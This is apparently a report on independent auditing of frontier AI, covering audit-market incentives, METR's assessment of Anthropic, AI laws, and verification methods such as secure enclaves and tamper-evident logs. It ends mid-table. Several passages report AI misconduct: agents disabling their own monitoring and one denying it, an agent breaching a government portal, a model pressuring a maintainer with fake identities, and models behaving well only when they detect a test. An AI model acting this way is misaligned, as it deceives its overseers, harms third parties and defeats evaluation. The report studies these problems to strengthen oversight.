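Accounting rules put so much emphasis on the appearance of independence because nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind. They can forbid an auditor from owning shares in a client or helping to manage it. In SOC 2 work, whoever sets up the security controls may not also judge whether they work. If Delve's platform did write the auditors' conclusions, the audits broke this rule even if every conclusion was correct. Delve replied that licensed outside firms sign the reports. If that is true, it answers part of the concern about appearance, but it doesn't establish whether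 those firms reached their own conclusions.

The Gujarat case shows that visible safeguards may achieve little. The auditors were outside firms with official certificates and a limit on how long they could serve a client, yet they reported at least 65% of excessive readings as compliant. The main threat to their independence was that clients chose and paid them, which most audit rules allow. Back-checks are a more direct test of actual independence because they check the auditor's results. They can't distinguish dishonesty from incompetence, but either is a reason to distrust the auditor's report.

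### What AI auditors could copy

Duflo and colleagues believe that the same conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, and in every such market they knew of, the company under audit hired the auditor directly. AI auditing has started the same way, with developers admitting outside evaluators on their own terms. The Gujarat results show that reputable-looking firms may slant their findings when a client can replace them, but no one has run a similar experiment on AI auditors, so we can't tell from these results how often they do so.

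The simplest change would be to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor at random from a qualified pool. An AI auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems, so a new draw every year would waste much of that effort. For complicated work such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. A term of perhaps three years, which the developer could not shorten or extend, would keep most of the benefit of random selection.

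Adverse selection needs a different remedy, because even an honest auditor can only assess the companies that apply. If audits are voluntary and nobody hears about failures, a careless developer can apply to several auditors and publish the one pass. A law could require every developer above a certain size to have an audit, as Gujarat did, and penalise those that avoid it. Where audits remain voluntary, a public list of every audit a developer began, including those it abandoned, would show whether it had tried several auditors to get a pass.

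Developers could still pay for audits through a levy, as long as the money went into a common pool and no auditor's fee depended on the result. The fee would have to cover the work, because testing an AI agent on long tasks can take a lot of computing time, and an auditor on a small fixed budget would be tempted to run fewer tests. The pool could pay for computing separately so that thorough testing did not reduce the auditor's profit.

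An accuracy bonus is harder to copy in AI audits. Two competent people measuring the same wastewater in Gujarat should get similar numbers, but an unusually skilled red team may find a dangerous behaviour that a second team misses. A bonus for agreement would then penalise the better team. A safer design would limit the bonus to work that others can reproduce, such as grading stored transcripts, and judge unusual findings by the evidence for them.

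**Back-checks.** A regulator could send a second team to repeat a random share of an auditor's work. If each audit had a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who made up one whole audit would escape 80% of the time. Repeating part of every audit would work better. If an auditor invented 10 of 200 test results, a second team that repeated a random 40 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one invented result. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the second team would regrade the stored answers or compare failure rates over many runs.

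The second team should also test the model that customers are using, without telling the developer when. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits in advance and could have run their cleaning equipment only on those days. A developer that knew the test date could similarly supply a more cautious version of its model.

Back-checks catch auditors who lie or do careless work, but they don't catch flawed tests. If a model recognises the standard safety test and behaves well only during it, the auditor and the back-checker will reach the same wrong answer. Gujarat already had well-established methods for measuring pollutants when the reform began, but AI evaluation often has no equivalent.

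For truthful reports to improve safety, someone also has to act on them. In Gujarat, the plants that improved were those facing severe penalties. If nobody would delay a release, cancel a contract or impose a fine because of an AI audit, better auditors would give the public more accurate information but might not make the models safer.

### Whether there are enough auditors

The main practical objection is that few people are qualified to join such a pool. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and their staff needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. Far fewer people know how to test a frontier AI model for dangerous abilities, and many of them work for the developers, used to work for them, or hope to. If three audit firms all depended on the same few developers, choosing among them at random would not make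 any of them independent.

An audit by an honest but unskilled team could be worse than none, because the team might find nothing wrong with a dangerous model, and its independence would make the false assurance more convincing. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, so a small, expert industry might police itself better than Gujarat's did. But they add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

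The shortage of auditors justifies starting small, but it is a weak reason to let developers choose their own. There are few frontier developers, so the first pool of auditors would not need to be large. Even with three qualified firms, taking the choice and the payment away from the developer would remove much of the reward for leniency. Better terms may also attract more auditors. In both years of the experiment, auditors offered to audit more plants under the new system than were available, probably because it paid well, even though it exposed them to back-checks.

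Back-checkers need not come from the same pool as auditors. In Gujarat, engineering colleges that never competed for these audits did the back-checks. For AI, government institutes that already test models could repeat the hardest evaluations. People with ordinary software skills could confirm that the auditor tested the right version of the model, that the logs were complete and that the published figures matched the logs, which would leave scarce experts more time for the tests that only they can do.

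## How frontier AI is evaluated and audited in practice

Few people are able to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and they mostly do so on terms its developer sets. By late 2026 the public had five sources of information about how safe these models are: developers' own reports, outside evaluators invited by developers, government institutes, public benchmarks, and ratings of whole companies.

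| | Who chooses the tests | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-report | The company | Anything the company holds | The company | A long report, sometimes with parts removed |
| Invited evaluator | The evaluator, within a scope the company accepts | What the company agrees to show | The evaluator, subject to the company's right to redact or even veto | Conclusions and some of the evidence |
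| Government institute | The institute, usually by agreement with the company | Often the model before its release | The institute, within its agreement with the company | Sometimes a report, sometimes nothing |
| Public benchmark | The people who maintain it | Usually only the model's answers | The maintainers, though companies choose which scores to advertise | Scores and rankings |
| Company rating | The rating organisation | Public documents and whatever the company volunteers | The rating organisation | Grades, with reasons |

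AI companies' reports on themselves have grown long. Anthropic's second Risk Report, which covers February to July 2026, runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers can check some of what companies publish about themselves. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses both public benchmarks, which others can repeat, and previously unpublished internal data to argue that AI is speeding up AI development.

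The best-known invited evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it free access to their models. The amount of information METR receives has varied a lot. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it relied partly on the company's answers to an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies and states that, except where noted, none of them withheld anything important to its conclusions.

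Anthropic used to have the right to veto some of METR's reviews, including the review of its August chapter on misaligned AI, for which METR read only the company's internal report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of the reviewers' conclusions changed. Under new terms Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment. Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies this by saying that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is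 commercially sensitive, so the evaluators examine it and report their conclusions to the public. METR now begins its reports with a statement about redactions, which partly serves the purpose of the proposed AI Assurance Levels, though without their fixed scale.

Other developers have promised something similar. On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

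The British and American government institutes that test models before release depend on developers for early access, but not for income.

Public benchmarks are the easiest of the five to repeat because anyone can run them on a released model. But outsiders cannot use them to test a model before its release, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Ratings such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades the main developers, make it easy to compare companies. But the panel relies on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by documenting its practices better without changing them.

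### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act now require part of this. The table lists the main duties they place on the largest developers, as enacted.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
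| Testing and documents | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and document this for the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments | Publish a safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

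None of these laws requires a model to pass an independent audit before release. The EU's AI Act comes closest to an outside check, because it lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. California's law requires a developer to state how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but doesn't require their involvement. The developer may make redactions to protect trade secrets or public safety if it describes what kind of material it removed, gives the reason and keeps the full text for five years. An official, but not an ordinary reader, could therefore check a redaction later.

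### Testing before release in the United States

At the federal level, testing before release depends on an executive order from June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

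*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The government's tests may well be the most thorough in the country, but customers can learn very little from a model's release if they don't know what the tests are or what counts as failing. They can't tell whether officials tested the model thoroughly and found nothing, found a fault that the developer fixed, or barely tested it. The same is true when a model returns after being withdrawn. In terms of the first section's imaginary audit regimes, outsiders don't know how often an unsafe model would pass.

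### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside check on a developer in 2026 concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim to investors in much the same terms. The factor of two mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

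METR started work inside Anthropic two days before the August report came out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the project, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

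METR published its results on November 5. Its central judgment was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

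The public part of the evidence comes from an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

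METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. But METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the answer.

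### Where METR and the company disagreed

METR could also compare the August report with a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

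In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was Anthropic's honest best guess, but only just. The public version left readers more certain than Anthropic was, and because the company had a threshold at exactly 2, they needed to know that it might already be past it.

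Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, went further and concluded from the published text that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. That same week, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have prompted the amendment, since Anthropic had read the assessment before publication to redact it. But Anthropic also had all the same data and might have reached the conclusion anyway.

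An invited evaluator can therefore publicly contradict its host on a point that matters to investors, and the host can let the contradiction stand. This is a better result than the Gujarat auditors achieved under the usual system. But it is only one case, and the two sides' estimates were close and they agreed about the overall risk.

### Why readers cannot check METR

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with its main limitation, which is that Anthropic could redact anything not already public and redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that it had seen evidence such as estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, but not what that evidence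 showed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The secrecy has a real justification, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But it leaves the published evidence too weak to support the conclusion on its own. A reader with only the benchmark index could defend any figure between 1.1 and 2.9, and has to trust METR to settle on 2 and attribute most of it to AI. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives news readers even less information, putting the figure at around 2 without mentioning the range or the redactions.

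Cotra, an outsider, also tried to test the conclusion with a simple model of research. An AI model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. If capability is growing twice as fast as before and growth in computing power has not sped up, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, it grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. The figure would be closer to 10 by now, because the easy ideas are found first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they work about 12 times as fast. The match is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because Cotra's assumptions are rough and the staff voted with emoji in the company's chat system.

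METR depended on Anthropic for evidence as well as for permission to publish. It worked from the company's records and interviews, and neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had good access to Anthropic's records but no evidence of its own to compare them with. Nothing suggests that the records were false, but METR would have had trouble finding out if they were.

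Critics had objected to the arrangement before it produced any results. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The November assessment partly answers these objections, since METR published something unwelcome. But METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so the objection about authority still holds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress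 demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would let at least one other body check METR's reading of the evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Invited evaluators learn a lot from conversations with staff, so a dispute at OpenAI matters beyond the people involved. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

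The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

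Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers sent to METR and what rules applied. The accounts could both be at least partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something that a policy forbids. Bot Mutiny reports that earlier in the year OpenAI had let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and that they found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

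Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. An evaluator learns less from its fifteen interviews if employees are unsure which answers could get them fired. A developer could reduce this problem by listing in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and letting the evaluator publish the list.

### Reporting incidents

Incidents also provide evidence about AI safety, although no one designs them as tests. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 20 the company described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.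 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI was much slower to disclose an incident that affected another party's systems. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

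The developer deserves some credit for publishing these cases, because reporting 19 incidents makes it look worse than a developer that reports none, even if the other has had more. In Gujarat, too, the plants with honest auditors looked dirtier in audit reports. But readers can't tell from a voluntary list how many cases the company left out, or how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. If the agents ran a hundred million tasks, 19 incidents might mean that they are very reliable or that hardly anyone was checking for incidents.

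The new laws may not close this gap. California's reporting duty centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might well not cover a minor breach of a foreign health portal. Even if it did, the report would go to an office in California. The people who run the breached system most need to know about the breach, and they need to know within days.

Government tests can cause incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says that during a UK AI Security Institute test, its model Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

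### When confidence went further than the evidence

In April 2025, one of Meta's models had a misleading rank on LMArena, a well-known leaderboard where users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1,417, which put it in second place. But the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different one. When the released version was added to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

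*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) then found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would, by chance, be about two standard errors too high on average. Chance can't explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd, though. Voters probably did prefer the experimental version's chattier answers, so the leaderboard measured that version fairly well, but it wasn't the version Meta released.

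Meta's announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version", and the company said that it tests all kinds of custom variants. It denied training the model on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules. It rejected the broader criticism, arguing that a developer who submits fewer versions than a rival isn't being treated unfairly. The policy may be fair to developers, but customers who saw the second-place ranking still had the wrong idea of which model they could download.

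Anthropic's risk reports contain two less dramatic examples of false assurance. In its August report, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is, it then changed its earlier rating for help with already known chemical and biological weapons. This counts as false assurance even if nobody lied, because for most of a year the company and everyone who relied on it believed that a safeguard was more complete than it was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* counts the August report as moderately good news because Anthropic revealed mistakes it could have kept quiet, but only on the assumption that it did not leave out the worst.

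The other example is Anthropic's previous report on the risks from automated research, published in February. In May METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR thought the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions made the survey weak evidence about the overall risk. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially at an earlier stage than the report considered. Much of the remaining evidence was not public, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers who accepted the February conclusion on the published argument were more confident than that argument justified, although the conclusion may still have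 been true. METR later agreed that the risk from the July models was low.

### When people did not believe sound work

Clear examples of sound work that people did not believe are much harder to find, because someone has to establish that the work was sound. The best candidate again concerns the speed of AI research. Developers had warned for some time that AI was accelerating their work. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated its own acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the document that accompanied a new model. Mowshowitz points out that many informed outsiders still expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Then METR published a figure of about 2, and Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

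Mowshowitz thinks these people should have believed the companies sooner, but their mistake was reasonable. A developer about to sell shares has an obvious interest in appearing to progress quickly, and outsiders, like buyers in the market for lemons, had no way to tell an honest estimate from a sales pitch. METR may have changed minds because it had less reason to exaggerate. Its assessment also included new data, the scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that on the public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and then continued at the old pace.

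The redactions could cause the same problem for METR, because readers can't tell from the report whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. If the evidence is as strong as METR implies, a careful reader who relies only on the published numbers will be less worried than the facts justify. If METR misread it, a reader who takes METR's word will be too worried.

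## Designs that let outsiders check confidential evidence

Readers of METR's assessment have to take METR's word about the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Election officials also have evidence they can't publish, since they have to convince the losing side without revealing how anyone voted. They can still publish nearly everything except the link between voters and votes. They also finalize the records before anyone learns which ballots the auditors will check, so nobody can adjust the records in response.

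### Fixing the records before the dice roll

The timetable below comes from the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024). The last column gives a possible counterpart in an AI audit.

| When | Colorado | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| At least 32 days before the election | The state publishes the risk limits | The auditor publishes the pass mark |
| At least 15 days before | Counties appoint audit boards from people the major parties nominate | The developer's critics nominate observers |
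| 10 days after | Counties submit their ballot manifests and machine records, with a digital fingerprint of each file | The developer registers a fingerprint of the model, and the auditor one of the test questions |
| 13 days after | Members of the public roll dice to choose the ballots | Dice choose the questions |
| Before counties finalise their results | Board members from different parties compare the paper with the machine records, and the state posts the results | Graders score the answers, and the auditor posts the results |

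The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single vote in the file changes the code, so a county that has submitted the code can't edit its records after the draw without being detected.

At the public meeting, the state picks members of the audience at random to take turns rolling a ten-sided die. In 2025 the meeting used 20 dice, one for each digit of the starting number, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The formula for choosing ballots is public, so anyone with the manifests can repeat the calculation and confirm that officials chose the right ballots.

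Counties send the fingerprints of their files to the state, but the rule doesn't itself require anyone to publish them before the dice are rolled. A voter who distrusts the Secretary of State has to take that office's word that the files stayed the same.

An AI audit could publish the fingerprints from the start. Suppose the auditor has a pool of 10,000 questions and 500 are chosen by dice. A developer that had obtained 200 of the 10,000 and trained its model to pass them would see only about 10 of them in the test, so on average the cheating would raise its score by at most 2 percentage points. If developers also had to register each version before testing it, the public would know how many they had tried. LMArena's users did not know that Meta had tried 27. Random selection doesn't correct flaws in the pool, so if all 10,000 questions are easy, the 500 will be too.

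Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, as many scientists do. They also want auditors to be free to follow up anything unexpected. An audit can do both if only results from the registered tests count towards a pass, but a serious unexpected finding outside those tests can still prevent one.

An auditor can register questions without publishing them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had trained on leaked test questions. Keeping questions secret reduces this risk, but outsiders then can't tell whether the questions are any good. The auditor could therefore publish the questions after using them, except any that would help someone build a weapon, and write new ones for the next audit. Brundage and colleagues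 also suggest planting distinctive "canary" text among the questions. If a later model can reproduce that text, it has probably trained on the questions.

### Observers who hope to find a fault

In Colorado, two board members from different parties fetch each sampled ballot, or watch county staff fetch it, and check the seal on the box against the custody log. If the board can't agree on what a voter meant, it records the disagreement. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (Eldridge, 2018) describes how Australia counts its federal ballots by hand in front of observers appointed by the candidates. These observers are useful because they have an incentive to find mistakes.

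Rival developers are the closest equivalent AI has to two parties contesting one seat, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's systems. But rivals may learn trade secrets from each other, and they share an interest in the industry's reputation. Academic critics, consumer groups and insurers would be more independent. They could watch the registration, the dice roll and the start of the test, and grade some of the answers, without seeing the model's internals, though they couldn't judge evidence they aren't allowed to see. Any confidentiality agreement they have to sign should let them say publicly whether the auditor followed the plan.

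After the comparison, Colorado's audit boards must report every discrepancy, with images of the ballots. If the state tells them to, counties must correct their preliminary results before certifying them, according to Verified Voting. Counties later remove voters' choices from the machine records only where someone could link a ballot to a particular voter. An AI auditor could likewise publish each failed answer and withhold only the dangerous details.

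### Checking votes that nobody can read

Colorado's voters still depend on officials and observers to look after the paper. End-to-end verifiable voting gives voters a way to check the count themselves. Bernhard and colleagues describe several systems, and a typical one in a polling place works like this:

1. The voter chooses a candidate. The machine encrypts the vote and prints a receipt that shows only the encrypted version.
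2. The voter either casts the ballot or challenges it. After a challenge, the machine must reveal what it encrypted, so the voter can see whether it recorded the right candidate. That ballot is no longer secret, so the voter discards it and starts again.
3. Officials post the encrypted votes on a public list that they can add to but not delete from.
4. Voters check that their receipts are on the list.
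5. Officials combine the encrypted votes, decrypt only the total and publish a proof that anyone can check with software of their own choice.

The last step is possible because, with some kinds of encryption, multiplying encrypted numbers gives their encrypted sum. Multiplying an encrypted 1, an encrypted 0 and an encrypted 1 gives an encrypted 2, so officials can add up the votes without reading any of them. The receipt doesn't reveal the vote, so voters can't use it to sell their votes.

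The challenge in step 2 works because the machine has to commit to an encrypted vote before the voter reveals whether they will challenge it. If voters challenge a random 5% of ballots, there is only a 0.6% chance that none of 100 altered votes will be challenged.

Takoma Park, Maryland, used such a system for its city elections in 2009 and 2011, and the Australian state of Victoria ran a small trial in 2014. But the checks help only if enough voters carry them out and officials report the failures. New South Wales took 280,000 votes online in 2015 through iVote, which was not end-to-end verifiable but let voters phone in to hear their votes read back. The electoral commission said 1.7% of iVote's users had done so and none had found a problem. More than a year later, it emerged that 10% of the attempts had failed to retrieve any vote. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that the same error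 rate across all the online votes could have changed who won at least one seat.

For AI, the counterpart of a challenge is a test question that the model can't distinguish from an ordinary request. Such a test is harder to disguise than a challenge in voting, because the model reads the whole question and may recognise a test from its wording. Receipts are easier to adapt to AI. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each answer comes with a signed record of which model produced it and how that model scored in its audit. A user who received a dangerous answer could show the record to a regulator.

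In principle, a developer could also use encryption to prove a model's score without revealing the model. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that such proofs take more computing power as the calculation gets more complex, which makes them impractical for heavy jobs such as running a large AI model. Prototypes therefore rely on special hardware.

### Running the test in secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This signed fingerprint, called an attestation, can show which model and test produced a result.

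In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the developer and the evaluator first agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave. Both check its attestation. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions. They review each other's code with the secret parts hidden, and the enclave runs the test only after both approve. It then releases the agreed result without revealing the questions to the developer or the model to the evaluator.

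In a 2024 pilot, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used five rows of test data on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Schnabl and colleagues then ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Doing without a graphics processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and using the enclave more than doubled it again. The team also had to compress the model to make it fit, which lowered its score on general-knowledge questions from 58.9% to 51.4%, so the compressed model's results are only a rough guide to the full model.

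In November 2026, Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, reported the first test of a company's proprietary model on another organisation's secret questions. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had seen before, from a safety test called AILuminate. Their partners were MLCommons, which owns the questions, and AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on its own secret questions. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, based on figures from the chip maker Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

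The pilot protected the questions from accidental leaks, but it offers less assurance to someone who distrusts Google. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, and here Google was both the cloud company and the developer. Google's services signed and checked the attestation, and AVERI agreed to go ahead although it could not inspect some of Google's code. The test also used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many.

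Physical access is another weakness. Imamura cites researchers who extracted the signing keys from current chips with equipment costing less than $1,000, which would let them forge attestations. Imamura therefore recommends a host with no reason to cheat for either side. If the manufacturer stops trusting a version of a chip's software after such a discovery, certificates from that version lapse and the auditor must rerun the test.

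Even a genuine attestation can mislead, because a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura proposes that the people relying on an audit specify the tests they require. A public list of audits that includes abandoned ones would also help.

### Logs that reveal tampering

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry, and updating that copy creates the same mismatch one entry later. Anyone who has kept the latest fingerprint can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

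Such a log can't reveal a conversation that the developer never entered, but users with receipts could. Suppose a developer left 300 bad conversations out of its log, and each of the 300 users had a 1% chance of looking for theirs. The chance that none of them noticed would be about 5%. The real chance is probably higher, because people who asked a chatbot for help with a crime are unlikely to check the log and complain.

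### Four levels of assurance

Hardware and logs can show that a test took place as described, but not whether a company's decisions are sound or its staff follow its policies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
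|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Abilities that only skilled testing reveals; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
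| 3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
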